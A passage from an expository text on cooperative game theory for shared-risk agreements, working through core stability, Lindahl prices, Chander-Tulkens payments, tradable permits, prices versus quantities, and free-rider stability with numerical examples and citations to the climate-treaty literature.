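where S ∪ T contains everyone in either coalition and S ∩ T everyone in both. This is equivalent to requiring that a player add at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one contained in it. The condition concerns the worths of coalitions, whereas convex harm concerns how one player's losses grow with risk.

The running example is convex under gamma. The first player to join adds 13.5, the second 14.5, the third 18.5 and the fourth 25.5. Shapley proved in 1971 that if the players in a convex game join one at a time, in any order, and each receives exactly what it adds, the resulting division is in the core. Each of the 24 possible orders in the example therefore gives a stable division. Averaging over all the orders gives each player 18. This average is called the Shapley value, and in a convex game it is also always in the core.

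The existence theorems do not depend on any of this. The gamma worths below, rounded to one decimal place, are for the case where each of the four players suffers R²/8.

| Players in the coalition | Worth | Worth per member | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| 2 | −28 | −14 | −15.5 |
| 3 | −9.2 | −3.1 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 49.2 |

Two players who cooperate do worse than two who act alone, because each outsider responds by raising its activity from 5 to 6. The game is therefore not convex. If each player were paid what it adds on joining, the second to join would get −15.5 and would rather leave and act alone for −12.5. But when everyone cooperates, an equal split is stable, because it gives each player 10, far more than any coalition could get per member by leaving.

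### When convexity fails only locally

Convexity often fails for mundane reasons. Suppose that any agreement between two or more players in the running example requires a secretariat and inspections at a fixed cost c. A pair is then worth 28 − c, which is less than two separate players are worth if c exceeds 1. Larger coalitions still add value as before. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) studies games with this kind of local failure. In these games, the convexity inequality must hold for any two coalitions that differ by at least three players in total, so it can fail only where replacing a single member turns one coalition into the other.

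The core of such a game can be empty, but the test is much shorter than Bondareva and Shapley's. Given that the grand coalition is worth at least as much as all the players acting alone, the core is non-empty exactly when

v(N) ≥ (sum of the worths of all coalitions of n − 1 players) / (n − 1).

For this class of games, only one set of balancing weights needs checking, the one that gives equal weight to every coalition of all but one player. The three-player garbage game is in this class and fails the test, because the value of the full coalition, −3, is less than the weighted sum of the two-player coalitions' values, −1.5.

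With the fixed cost, the running example passes this test for any c, because 72 − c always exceeds 62 − 4c/3. The grand coalition is worth at least as much as four separate players until c exceeds 18, when the cost has used up the whole gain from cooperation. A stable division therefore exists for any c up to 18, even though convexity fails once c exceeds 1. The game with harm of R²/8 is also in this class, because only the comparisons between single players violate convexity.

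Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games*, impose a stricter condition that guarantees a nonempty core. Of the three pairs that can be formed from any three different coalitions, at least two must satisfy the convexity inequality. Paying each player what it adds then gives a core division for at least one order of joining. Finding such an order requires calculating the worths of a number of coalitions roughly proportional to the number of players.

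In one example, a design firm and a manufacturer can complete a project worth 1, but their technical standards are incompatible. Without a systems integrator, the incompatibility costs them 4, so together they are worth −3. All three together are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth nothing. If the design firm joins first, the manufacturer second and the integrator last, they get 0, −3 and 4 respectively, and the manufacturer would rather leave. If the integrator joins second and the manufacturer last, the manufacturer gets 1 and the others get nothing, which is stable. The Shapley value, which averages over all orders, gives the two firms −1/6 each. This division is outside the core, so averaging no longer guarantees stability.

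The same paper models a rule of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, under which two states in a dispute cannot veto a decision directing them to seek conciliation. The resulting game meets the 2/3 condition but need not be convex.

Applying either condition still requires knowing the worths. The conditions save work when the structure of the problem shows where convexity can fail, as with a fixed cost of cooperation. Otherwise, checking that a game belongs to either class means comparing the worths of a great many coalitions. The second class is also narrow. For example, it excludes the R²/8 game, which violates convexity for every pair of single players. Three single players form three such pairs, and the condition allows only one failure.

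### Running the test in practice

In practice, a linear programme replaces the search through balancing weights. Let zᵢ be the amount player i receives. The programme is:

- minimize z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ;
- subject to the members of every coalition S, including the grand coalition, receiving at least v(S) in total.

If the minimum equals v(N), the core is non-empty and the solver returns a division in it. If the minimum is higher, the core is empty. The solver also returns balancing weights, which show whose demands conflict. When outsiders stay together in the running example, the minimum is 78 and each player alone has a weight of 1, so the conflict is among players who each want to be the only one to leave.

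The difference between the minimum and v(N), here 78 − 72 = 6, is the smallest outside subsidy that would make the agreement stable, if the players receive it only when everybody stays. This amount is sometimes called the cost of stability.

The least core answers a different question: how costly leaving would have to be, if there is no outside money. A second programme finds it, as set out by Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, a paper that applies the idea to image classifiers:

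- minimize ε, with ε at least 0;
- subject to the players receiving exactly v(N) in total, and every smaller coalition S receiving at least v(S) − ε.

The divisions that achieve the smallest ε form the least core. This ε can be read as a fixed charge on any coalition that leaves, just large enough to make some division stable. The two measures can differ widely.

| Game | Smallest charge on leaving (ε) | Smallest outside subsidy |
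|---|---|---|
| Running example, gamma | 0 | 0 |
| Running example, outsiders stay together | 1.5 | 6 |
| Harm of R²/32, outsiders stay together | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| Garbage game with three players | 1 | 1.5 |

In the running example, a charge of 1.5 would deter any single player from leaving, but a subsidy has to pay that amount to all four. In the garbage game, each pair falls short by 1, but money paid to one player helps satisfy two pairs at once, so a subsidy of 0.5 per player is enough. Both figures are worth reporting because the charge a treaty must impose on leavers is much smaller than the total a sponsor must pay to reward everyone for staying.

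When the core is non-empty, the second programme can also find the division with the largest safety margin, provided ε may be negative. Under gamma, the equal split gives every coalition at least 4.5 more than its worth, so the agreement would remain stable even if the estimates of all those worths were too low by 4.5. When the fourth player suffers no harm, the largest margin is only 2.25, and a total side payment of 6.75 achieves it.

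The number of coalitions doubles with each additional player, although there are fewer cases to check when some players are identical, because only the number of each type in a coalition matters. For larger games, a solver can start with a few coalitions, find another whose demand the proposed division doesn't meet, add it and solve again. If the smallest total payout that meets the demands of some coalitions exceeds v(N), the core is empty, since adding demands cannot lower that total. Otherwise, an unchecked coalition may still have a reason to leave. Sampling coalitions at random can also miss such a coalition, and Nagarajan and colleagues cite evidence from image classifiers that sampling can make harmful features harder to identify.

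## Calculating the price of risk and the payments between members

A linear programme can find a stable division if the value of every coalition is known, but it doesn't give members a reason to limit their activity, as a price on risk does. Once risk has a price, payments between members determine who gains from the agreement. In some games, a short formula gives payments that no coalition would reject.

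### Deriving the price

To derive the price, treat the shared risk R as a choice of its own and require it to cover everything the players do. The joint problem is then:

- maximize b₁(x₁) + … + bₙ(xₙ) − d₁(R) − … − dₙ(R);
- subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ R.

The Lagrangian combines the two lines by putting a price p on the constraint:

L = Σ bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σ dᵢ(R) + p(R − Σ xᵢ).

At the optimum, a small change in any of the choices leaves L unchanged. For the activities, this means that bᵢ′(xᵢ) = p for every player who is active at all. For the shared risk, it means that

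p = d₁′(R) + d₂′(R) + … + dₙ′(R).

Together these give the joint condition already used for the running example, where p is 4.

The same Lagrangian can be written as

L = Σ [bᵢ(xᵢ) − pxᵢ] + [pR − Σ dᵢ(R)].

Each player's activity now appears in a separate term. A player who knows p and its own gains can work out its part of the joint optimum without knowing anything about the others. If each unit costs a player 4, it chooses 6 units on its own.

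The charge and any harm the player already counts have to add up to 4 per unit. A player that counts its own harm of 1 should therefore be charged only 3, the harm it does to the others. If it were charged the full 4, it would stop at 5 units, which is too few. A government can tax its firms at the full 4 without double counting, since the firms ignore the harm to the country as a whole. Chander and Tulkens (2011), in *The Kyoto Protocol, the Copenhagen Accord, the Cancun Agreements, and beyond*, point out that a country looking after its own interests would already tax fuel at its own marginal harm. An agreement would then raise the tax to the sum of all countries' marginal harms. They doubt that countries are so consistent. American energy prices were low enough to suggest that the United States was not even counting the harm to itself.

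The price must also be calculated from the marginal harms at the optimum. If each player's harm is R²/32, another unit adds 8 to the players' total harm when there is no agreement, but only 5 at the optimum. A full charge of 8 would cut each player's activity to 2, below the best level of 5.

### A market for a fixed total

Flåm builds a core division directly from such prices. In his model each member consumes, produces and pollutes, and there can be any number of goods and pollutants, each with its own price. A member's output rises with its own emissions, its payoff rises with its consumption, and both fall with total emissions.

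His existence theorem assumes that players who leave, whom he calls "excessive free-riders", pollute more than those who cooperate. The price solution does not need this assumption. It applies once members have signed a contract that fixes total emissions and gives each member the right to part of them. A coalition that objects can then only refuse to trade with the others. It has to manage with its own rights, and the harm to its members stays the same because total emissions are fixed.

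Under Flåm's solution, each member receives the best profit it can make when it pays the price for all its emissions, plus the value of its rights at that price. Suppose the contract in the running example fixes total emissions at 24 and gives each player six rights. At a price of 4, a player gains 42 from its activity, pays 24 for six units of emissions and collects 24 for its six rights. This leaves the player with 42, or 18 after subtracting harm.

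A duality argument shows that no group would do better by trading only among its own members. The group's plan for such trades would use exactly the rights the group holds, so its net cost to the group would be zero at any price. Each member could have bought its part of that plan in the open market, and it chose the option it liked best there. Together, the members therefore do at least as well in the open market.

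This reasoning works at any price, but at the wrong price the players together count on more than is available. At a price of 5, each player would choose 5 units, sell one right and count on 42.5 before harm. At a price of 3, each would choose 7 units, buy one right and also count on 42.5. At either price, the four players would count on a total of 170, but 24 units of activity can yield at most 168. The two totals are equal only at a price of 4.

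Borglin and Flåm (2007) show in *Risk Exchange as a Market or Production Game* that the smallest such shortfall at any price equals the duality gap, a standard measure in optimization. The gap is zero under the usual conditions with concave gains, but other payoffs can leave a gap that no price eliminates. They apply the argument to power stations that have promised to deliver electricity, one dependent on rain, another on glacier meltwater, and a third on fuel. The stations can pool their commitments and price electricity separately for each kind of weather. Each station's risk harms only that station, so this is an ordinary market. Emissions also become an ordinary market once a contract has fixed their total.

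The members may not need anyone to compute the price. *Pooling, Pricing and Trading of Risks* (Flåm, 2006) outlines how repeated trades between pairs of players can lead to a core division supported by prices. In the running example, a player using 5 units would gain about 5 from one more unit, and a player using 7 would lose about 3 by giving one up. Both benefit from trading a unit at any price in between, and such trades remain possible until everybody uses 6 units.

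Flåm claims that prices can carry out the treaty "in large part", but they cannot carry out the contract itself. Suppose the contract gives the first player 3 rights and the others 7 each. The first player buys 3 more at a price of 4 and ends up with a payoff of 6 after harm. Refusing to trade would leave it with 1.5, so the market outcome is in the core of Flåm's fixed-total game. But if the player can leave the treaty and the others then act singly, it gets 13.5. In *The Kyoto Protocol*, Chander, Tulkens and colleagues (1999) also distinguish the core of the original game from the core of the market that results once quotas are in place, where the shared harm is no longer part of the problem.

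### Lindahl prices

Prices can also determine who gets the rights. Under Lindahl prices, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, each player has its own price for what everyone shares. In a game with a shared risk, a player pays p for each unit it adds and receives a personal price pᵢ for each unit of the total. This personal price equals the player's marginal harm at the optimum. The personal prices add up to p, so the payments balance.

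At these prices, every player wants the same total risk. For example, when each of the four players suffers a loss of R²/32 from a total risk of R, the personal price is 1.25. A player who could choose the total would maximize 1.25R − R²/32 by setting R to 20, which is the joint optimum.

With x* and R* for the optimal choices, player i's payoff is

uᵢ = [bᵢ(xᵢ*) − pxᵢ*] + [pᵢR* − dᵢ(R*)].

Each bracket is the most the player could get at those prices. Suppose a coalition S leaves, its members' activities add up to x(S), and the shared risk becomes R(S). Let p(S) be the sum of its members' personal prices. The activities and the risk that follow the departure cannot raise either bracket, so

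total of uᵢ over S ≥ v(S) − [p × x(S) − p(S) × R(S)].

The Lindahl payoffs satisfy the coalition whenever the last bracket is zero or negative, which means that

x(S)/R(S) ≤ p(S)/p.

The coalition has no reason to leave if its share of the risk created after it leaves is no larger than its share of the total marginal harm.

In the running example under the gamma convention, every coalition meets the condition. A lone player would create 9 of 36 units of risk, or 25 percent, and bears 25 percent of the harm. A pair would create 47 percent of the risk and bears 50 percent of the harm, and a trio would create 70 percent and bears 75 percent. If the outsiders stayed together, a lone player would create 9 of 30 units, or 30 percent of the risk, while still bearing 25 percent of the harm, so the guarantee would fail. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that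 a coalition would leave. In this case the lone player would leave, because 19.5 is more than 18.

Bergstrom and Rader found that Lindahl prices can fail even the lenient alpha test. In their game of two players who annoy each other, suppose the first can choose any activity up to 3 and the second any up to 2. The Lindahl outcome has both at 1, with a payoff of ½ each. But the first player can guarantee itself 3 − 2²/2 = 1 by choosing 3, even if the other chooses 2. They also prove that the Lindahl outcome is in the core if coalitions cannot harm outsiders. Under Lindahl prices, everyone in effect starts from a world with no harmful activity and pays for each departure from it, but a player who can pollute freely without an agreement has no reason to accept that starting point.

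### When some players suffer more than others

Suppose the four players still each gain 10x − x²/2 from their activity, but another unit of risk harms the first player by 2, the second and third by 1 each, and the fourth not at all. The marginal harms still add up to 4, so at the joint optimum each player's activity level is still 6 and the price of risk is still 4.

If each player received 6 permits, there would be no trade. The fourth player would get 42, but it can get 50 by ignoring the agreement, so it would quit. Granting permits in proportion to past activity helps a little. The players chose 8, 9, 9 and 10 before the agreement, so the fourth would receive 6⅔ permits and end up with about 44.7, which is still less than 50. These examples support van Steenberghe's (2004) general warning in *Core-stable and equitable allocations of greenhouse gas emission permits* that rules people call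 equitable, such as equal permits per head or permits based on past emissions, do not necessarily give a division in the core.

Chander and Tulkens's payments start from what each player gives up. The cost of restraint is the gain a player loses by going from its reference activity, normally its activity with no agreement, to the optimum. Each player gets a refund of its own cost of restraint and then pays a share of everybody's total cost, in proportion to its marginal harm:

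payment to i = cost to i − (dᵢ′ / Σ dⱼ′) × total cost to all players.

*Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2005) evaluates the marginal harms in this formula at the optimum. The payments add up to zero, so an agency could administer them without money of its own. The payments in the unequal example are as follows.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
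|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of risk | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Activity with no agreement | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 36 |
| Payoff with no agreement | −24 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 50 | 53 |
| Payoff at the optimum, before payments | −6 | 18 | 18 | 42 | 72 |
| Cost of restraint | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 29 |
| Share of total cost | 14.5 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 0 | 29 |
| Payment received | −8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8 | 0 |
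| Final payoff | −14.5 | 18.25 | 18.25 | 50 | 72 |

The first player pays most of the total and still does far better than the −24 it would get with no agreement. The division is in the gamma-core because no coalition would gain by leaving. The fourth player would do equally well by leaving alone, and every other coalition would lose at least 4.25. For example, the second and fourth players could get 64 by leaving together, compared with 68.25 if they stay.

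When harm is proportional to the risk, no coalition can do better by acting alone. If a coalition S has its own plan for cutting back, the grand coalition could copy that plan and leave everyone else's activity unchanged. The members of S would avoid the same harm, but under the formula they would pay only part of the cost, and other players who also benefit would pay the rest. The grand coalition's actual plan is at least as good as this copy, and the members of S share in any improvement because the formula divides the net gain in proportion to marginal harm.

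For instance, if the first two players left together, they would cut their activity by 3 units, avoid 9 of harm and lose 6.5 in gains, for a net benefit of 2.5. If all four players carried out the same cut under the formula, the pair would bear only three quarters of that loss, and its benefit would rise to about 4.1. At the joint optimum, the benefit is 14.25.

### Replacing the payments with permits

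Governments may refuse to write explicit payments into a treaty. When the Kyoto Protocol was new, Chander and colleagues observed that the institutions to handle such payments hardly existed. Tradable permits can replace the payments. A player whose payment is T receives 6 + T/4 permits, uses 6 and trades the difference at a price of 4 each. The four players receive 3.875, 6.0625, 6.0625 and 8 permits, which add up to the optimal 24. The first player buys 2.125 permits for 8.5, and the fourth sells 2 for 8.

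The same price and the same activities go with many different grants.

| How permits are granted | Permits | Final payoffs | In the gamma-core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6, 6, 6, 6 | −6, 18, 18, 42 | No |
| By past activity | 5.33, 6, 6, 6.67 | −8.7, 18, 18, 44.7 | No |
| By marginal harm (Lindahl) | 12, 6, 6, 0 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | No |
| To match Chander and Tulkens's payments | 3.875, 6.0625, 6.0625, 8 | −14.5, 18.25, 18.25, 50 | Yes |

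The price makes the agreement efficient, and the grants determine whether it is stable. In all three unstable cases, the fourth player is the one who would leave.

A market price is useful only if the total number of permits is right. With 28 permits instead of 24, each player would use 7 and the price would be 3, although a unit of risk would still cause harm of 4. The same caution applies to price estimates for the Kyoto Protocol. Chander and colleagues reproduce calculations by Ellerman and Decaux that put the marginal cost of cutting the first 100 million tons of carbon at $3.50 a ton in China, $12 in the United States, $40 in the European Union and $350 in Japan. With differences this large, countries could gain much from trade, and the estimated price in a worldwide market was $24.75 a ton. But that price is the marginal cost of meeting the Kyoto targets, which nobody had shown to be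 optimal.

To use the formula, the players must also agree on reference levels. In the example, a player that ignored even its own harm would choose a level of 10. If that were everyone's reference level, the grants would be 4, 6, 6 and 8, and the final payoffs would be −14, 18, 18 and 50. These payoffs are still in the gamma-core, but the change moves half a unit of payoff from the second and third players to the first.

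The stakes are larger between countries. Chander and Tulkens expect developing countries to object to references based on current emissions, because theirs are low now and will rise as they grow richer. India and China argued for equal emissions per head. Chander and Tulkens think this would also be unacceptable, and ask why a country's population should earn it permits if its past emissions do not. They think countries are more likely to accept a standard based on emissions per unit of national income, though growing economies would have to keep tightening it.

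Other payments are also stable. In the example, any payment to the fourth player from 8 to 16 is compatible with the gamma-core, if the others divide the cost suitably. Chander and Tulkens's formula gives it 8, which only covers its cost of restraint. The whole net gain of 19 goes to the players who suffer from the risk. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge that their solution strongly favours victims over polluters. It also leaves the fourth player with no margin, so a small error in estimating its gains could make it leave. An extra half permit would give it a margin of 2.

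### A charge or a fixed total

A charge with suitable rebates can reproduce any of these permit schemes. A full charge of 4 on 24 units raises 96. If each player gets back 4 for every permit it would have received, the rebates are 15.5, 24.25, 24.25 and 32, and the final payoffs are the same as under the permit scheme. The rebates must not depend on what a player does after the agreement starts, or they would weaken that player's incentive to cut back.

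The two instruments have different effects when the members set them without knowing exactly how much the players will gain. A charge fixes the marginal cost of activity and lets the total vary, while permits fix the total and let the price vary. Martin Weitzman compared them in 1974, and *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) restates the rule, which is to use a price when the marginal benefit of control is flatter than its marginal cost, and a quantity when it is steeper. The marginal benefit of control is the harm avoided by reducing risk by one unit, and its marginal cost is the gain given up.

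This example again has four identical players. After they set the charge or the number of permits, everyone's marginal gain turns out to be either 12 − x or 8 − x, with equal probability. The players treat the charge as the full cost of a unit. The last two columns show how far the total payoff falls short of what the players could achieve if they could adjust the agreement afterwards.

| Harm to each player | Full charge | Permits | Loss with the charge | Loss with permits |
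|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| R²/32 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| R²/8 | 8 | 8 | 25.6 | 1.6 |

When harm is proportional to risk, each unit of risk does 4 of harm, so a charge of 4 is right whatever the gains turn out to be. If each added unit does much more harm than the last, letting the total vary is very harmful, and permits do much better than a charge. In the middle case, the two do equally well because marginal harm rises as steeply as marginal gain falls.

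Newell and Pizer estimate in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that, for climate change, a price-based policy yields several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. The harm from carbon dioxide depends on the stock that has built up in the atmosphere. One year's emissions change that stock only slightly, so the harm from another ton hardly depends on how much the world emits that year. For a risk with a sharp threshold, a limit on the total would be better.

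The 2019 paper also considers several jurisdictions that choose their own instruments strategically. Weitzman finds that if their uncertainties are independent, each does best by applying the original rule to its own benefits and costs. A country can use this rule to regulate in its own interest, but the rule doesn't make it count the harm it does to others.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends the 1974 comparison to tradable permits and finds that fixed, untradable limits can be more efficient when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Units of a shared risk are perfect substitutes, but emissions that cause acid rain are not, because selling a permit to a factory upwind of a forest moves the damage as well as the emissions.

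### Why players misstate their harm

All these calculations require every player's marginal harm, which players have reasons to misstate. Economists first used the term "free riding" for this kind of concealment, which Chander and Tulkens distinguish from refusing to join an agreement. They concede that their own payments are vulnerable to such concealment. A player who understates its harm pays a smaller share of the cost, but also lowers the price and so gets less protection.

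Suppose the first player in the unequal example claims a marginal harm of 1 instead of 2, and the members calculate the price and payments from the reported figures. The price falls to 3, each player chooses 7, and the shared risk rises from 24 to 28. The first player now pays 1.5 instead of 8.5. Its true payoff is −12, which is 2.5 higher than if it had reported honestly. The second and third players lose 2.25 each, and the total payoff falls by 2. If the first player claimed no harm, it would gain only 0.5 over honest reporting, because the shared risk would rise to 32.

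Lindahl prices encourage players to exaggerate their harm because they compensate players for it, whereas a rule that charges players according to their harm encourages them to understate it. If the second player claimed a marginal harm of 2 instead of 1, the price would rise to 5 and the player would receive 8 of the 20 permits. It would use 5 and sell 3, and its true payoff would be 32.5 instead of 18.

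Borglin and Flåm assume that no member misrepresents its payoff, which they consider reasonable if the data are common knowledge, easy to observe or honestly reported. Independent studies could supply some of the figures for climate change. But Chander and colleagues expected that, with so much money at stake, interested parties would press governments to conceal the statistics or not to collect them.

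### Markets with few traders

The permit scheme also assumes that every trader takes the price as given, which is doubtful with four players. In the unequal example, the first player is the only buyer and buys almost all its permits from the fourth. If the first player takes into account that buying less lowers the price, while the others take the price as given, it does best to buy 1.7 permits instead of 2.125. The price then falls to about 3.86, and the fourth player ends up with about 49.7, less than the 50 it could get by leaving. A small amount of market power can therefore break an agreement that would be stable if every trader took the price as given.

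If the fourth player uses its power as a seller instead, it sells 1.6 permits at about 4.13 and gets slightly more than 50, mostly at the first player's expense. In both cases the players' activities are no longer equal, and the total payoff falls by about 0.1.

Models of such markets usually let a few large traders influence the price and assume that the rest accept it. Godal found no satisfactory way to decide which countries were price-takers when simulating the Kyoto permit market, so *Strategic markets in property rights without price-takers* models all of them as strategic. Chander and Tulkens recommend opening the market to as many countries as possible and oppose limits on how much they may trade. They recognize an exception for countries that break their commitments, because exclusion from the market, though it hurts everybody, was the only threat the members could use against them.

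A small group of players can avoid the problem by writing the payments into the agreement, or by having an agency buy and sell permits at the calculated price. Both remedies prevent traders from influencing the price, but they depend on accurate reports of harm, since no market then corrects the figures.

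## Checking whether a single member would free ride

An agreement can be in the gamma-core, with payments that satisfy every coalition, and still give each member a reason to leave. Under the gamma convention, the other members are assumed to split up after a departure. If they stay together, the member that left benefits from their restraint without restraining itself.

### Internal and external stability

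Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues devised a test for this temptation in 1983, in a study of price cartels. A firm outside a cartel enjoys the high price without cutting its own output. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied the idea to environmental treaties in 1993, followed by Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In the simplest version one group cooperates and everybody else acts singly. Let uᵢ(S) be player i's payoff when the group S cooperates. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, call the group stable if it meets two conditions:

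- internal stability: uᵢ(S) ≥ uᵢ(S without i) for every member i;
- external stability: uⱼ(S) ≥ uⱼ(S with j) for every outsider j.

In other words, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. After either move, the group's members choose what is best for them jointly. The payoffs in the running example, with equal shares, are as follows.

| Size of the cooperating group | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all four |
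|---|---|---|---|
| No group | – | 13.5 | 54 |
| 2 | 14 | 15.5 | 59 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 66 |
| 4 | 18 | – | 72 |

To decide whether to leave, a member compares its own payoff with an outsider's payoff one row up, where the group has one member fewer. A member of the group of four gets 18 but would get 19.5 by leaving, so the full agreement is not stable. A member of the group of three gets 15.5 either way, and since a tie counts as staying, this group is internally stable. It is also externally stable, because the fourth player gets 19.5 outside and would get only 18 by joining. A group of two also passes both tests, although each outsider would do equally well by joining.

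The gamma test compares the same 18 with the 13.5 in the first row. The two tests therefore differ only in what the other three are assumed to do after a member leaves.

### Why stable groups are small

Consider a player that leaves a group of k. Its activity rises from 10 − k to 9, which adds (k² − 1)/2 to its gain. Each of the k − 1 players left behind now has one partner fewer to consider and raises its own activity by 1. Together with the leaver's own increase, this adds 2(k − 1) to the shared risk. A member therefore stays as long as

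(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1),

which holds only up to k = 3. A player that leaves a group of four gains 7.5 from its extra activity and suffers 6 from the extra risk.

This condition does not depend on the total number of players, so the largest stable group has three members whether there are four players or eight. With four players, that group achieves 12 of the 18 that full cooperation would gain, or 67 percent, but with eight it achieves only 36 of 196, or 18 percent. Barrett's 1994 paper similarly concludes that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

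Accelerating harm worsens the free-rider problem, because outsiders respond to a group's restraint by doing more. The next table covers the three versions of harm used so far, with four players in each.

| Harm to each player | Share in the full agreement | Payoff from leaving if the rest disband | Payoff from leaving if the rest carry on | Largest stable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 18 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 3 |
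| R²/32 | 25 | 16 | 29.9 | 2 |
| R²/8 | 10 | −12.5 | 29.6 | None |

In the last case, full cooperation raises the total payoff from −50 to 40, by far the largest improvement of the three, but not even an agreement between two members is stable. The full agreement can do better on this test if the loss is bounded, which is one of the situations where the convexity assumptions fail.

### Whether the others would really disband

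Chander and Tulkens concede that the remaining members may sensibly tolerate the departure of a minor player. If a departing player had a lot to cut, or was paying much of the cost, they think it more rational for the others to threaten to split up. That player would then expect its no-agreement payoff if it left, and so would stay. They complain that the internal stability test "legitimates free riding".

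Barrett objected in a 2003 book, *Environment and Statecraft*, that the threat is not credible. In the running example, disbanding would leave each of the other three players worse off by 2. Once a player has left, the threat has already failed, and the others have no immediate reason to carry it out.

Chander and Tulkens answer that the threat is rational for players who look far enough ahead. For the proof they rely on a paper of Chander's that later appeared as *The gamma-core and coalition formation* (2007). A repeated version of the running example illustrates how foresight could help. Suppose that the three disband for one period after a departure and that the leaver then comes back. Each of the three gets 13.5 for one period and 18 in every later one, instead of 15.5 for ever. This is worth doing if they value a payoff in the next period at no less than 4/9 of the same payoff now.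 For n identical players the fraction is

((n − 2)/(n − 1))²,

which is about 0.73 for eight players and approaches 1 as the number grows. The threat therefore demands more patience from a larger group.

However, the leaver might not come back. If it expects the other three to become dissatisfied with 13.5 and regroup without it, it will wait for its 19.5. Either expectation can sustain itself, so repeating the game does not settle which convention is right. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge the general difficulty that attempts to derive cooperation from individual choices often lead to several equilibria. Barrett's 1994 paper also uses a repeated game and requires the treaty to be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the players never all prefer to call off a punishment and start again. Its conclusion about large numbers of countries is as pessimistic as in the model without repetition.

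Foresight can also help an agreement without deliberate punishment, because one departure may lead to others. With eight players, a member of the full agreement gets 2 and would get 19.5 if it left and the other seven stayed together. But each of those seven would then get −4.5 and have a reason to leave too. Suppose players leave one at a time, never return, and foresee where the departures will end. Working up from the smallest groups then shows that only groups of two, three, five and eight last. The first player to leave the group of eight would end up with −2.5, outside a group of five, so it does better to stay. With four players, the full agreement fails under the same assumptions, because the other three would stay together after one left.

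Another option is to ask less of each member. Chander and Tulkens report Barrett's argument that a "broad but shallow" treaty can be better than a narrow but deep one. Suppose the four players agree on 7 units each instead of 6, which gives each of them 17.5. If one leaves, the other three raise theirs to 7⅔ each, and the shared risk becomes 32. The leaver also gets 17.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. The total payoff under the four-player agreement is 70, which is less than the 72 at the joint optimum but more than the 66 under an agreement among three.

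The shallow agreement still contains a threat, since the three could do better by cutting back to 7 after the departure. But they would gain only about 0.2 each by doing so, compared with the 2 each they would save by not disbanding, so a small amount of commitment is enough. Chander and Tulkens doubt that a model with identical countries, such as Barrett's, can establish the general claim, and the same doubt applies to this example.

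### Paying members to stay

In the running example, the four players' demands exceed the total, so no side payments can stabilize the full agreement. When players differ, payments can do more. Eyckmans and Finus begin with each member's claim, the amount it could get by leaving while the others carried on. They call a group "potentially internally stable" if its total payoff covers all these claims:

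v(S) ≥ sum over the members i of uᵢ(S without i).

Their scheme gives every member its claim and then divides the rest in any proportions, as long as nobody's share is negative. The proportions don't affect which groups are stable, so members can argue about fairness without endangering the agreement.

In the unequal example from the discussion of payments, one more unit of risk lowers the four players' payoffs by 2, 1, 1 and 0. If one player left and the rest carried on, the leaver would get −16, 19.5, 19.5 or 50. These amounts add up to 73, only 1 more than the full agreement's total of 72, so the agreement cannot give every player as much as it would get by leaving. The fourth player would get 50 even if the others disbanded, because it gains nothing from their restraint. Chander and Tulkens make the same point about a pure polluter, which has nothing to free ride on. Their payments give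 the second and third players 18.25 each, less than the 19.5 from leaving, so these two would leave if they expected the others to carry on.

Some groups of three can cover their claims. The first, second and fourth players together get 46.5 and claim 43.5, which leaves 3 to share. The second player needs no compensation to stay, but the first must pay the fourth at least 4.5. With the third player outside, the total for all four is 66, compared with 53 without an agreement. No other group that can cover its claims gives a higher total.

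Eyckmans and Finus's scheme aims for the potentially stable group that gives members and outsiders together the highest total payoff, which need not be the largest group. In their four-player example, full cooperation yields 17⅔, but the claims add up to 18⅔. The scheme stabilizes a group of three, which gives all four players a total of 13⅓, about 75 percent of the maximum. If members instead divide their payoff by the Shapley value, no group is stable. A bargaining rule with unequal weights stabilizes only a pair, with a total of 8.

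They argue by contradiction that outsiders would not want to join the best potentially stable group. If an outsider wanted to join, the enlarged group could also cover its claims and would have a higher total. The higher total requires more than the 2009 paper's assumption that outsiders benefit when a group grows. Suppose that three players get nothing on their own, one pair is worth 10, anyone outside a pair gets 1, and all three together are worth 9. The third player would join that pair for a share of the surplus, although the total would fall from 11 to 9. In the running and unequal examples, every additional member raises the total, so the conclusion holds there.

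Even with these payments, free riding can keep some players out of the agreement. Eyckmans and Finus cite a climate model with six world regions, in which the scheme stabilizes groups of at most four. The scheme also requires knowing what each member would get by leaving. Chander and Tulkens object that such a scheme rewards free riders, and they ask why a player bargaining over its possible departure would truthfully reveal what it would get.

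### Shared catastrophes in the laboratory

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied how people behave when they share a risk and nobody can force them to contribute. Each player in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the rest of their money. If it did not, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version. Most groups failed to reach the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 percent version as a baseline, reports that only about half of the original groups succeeded even at that level of risk.

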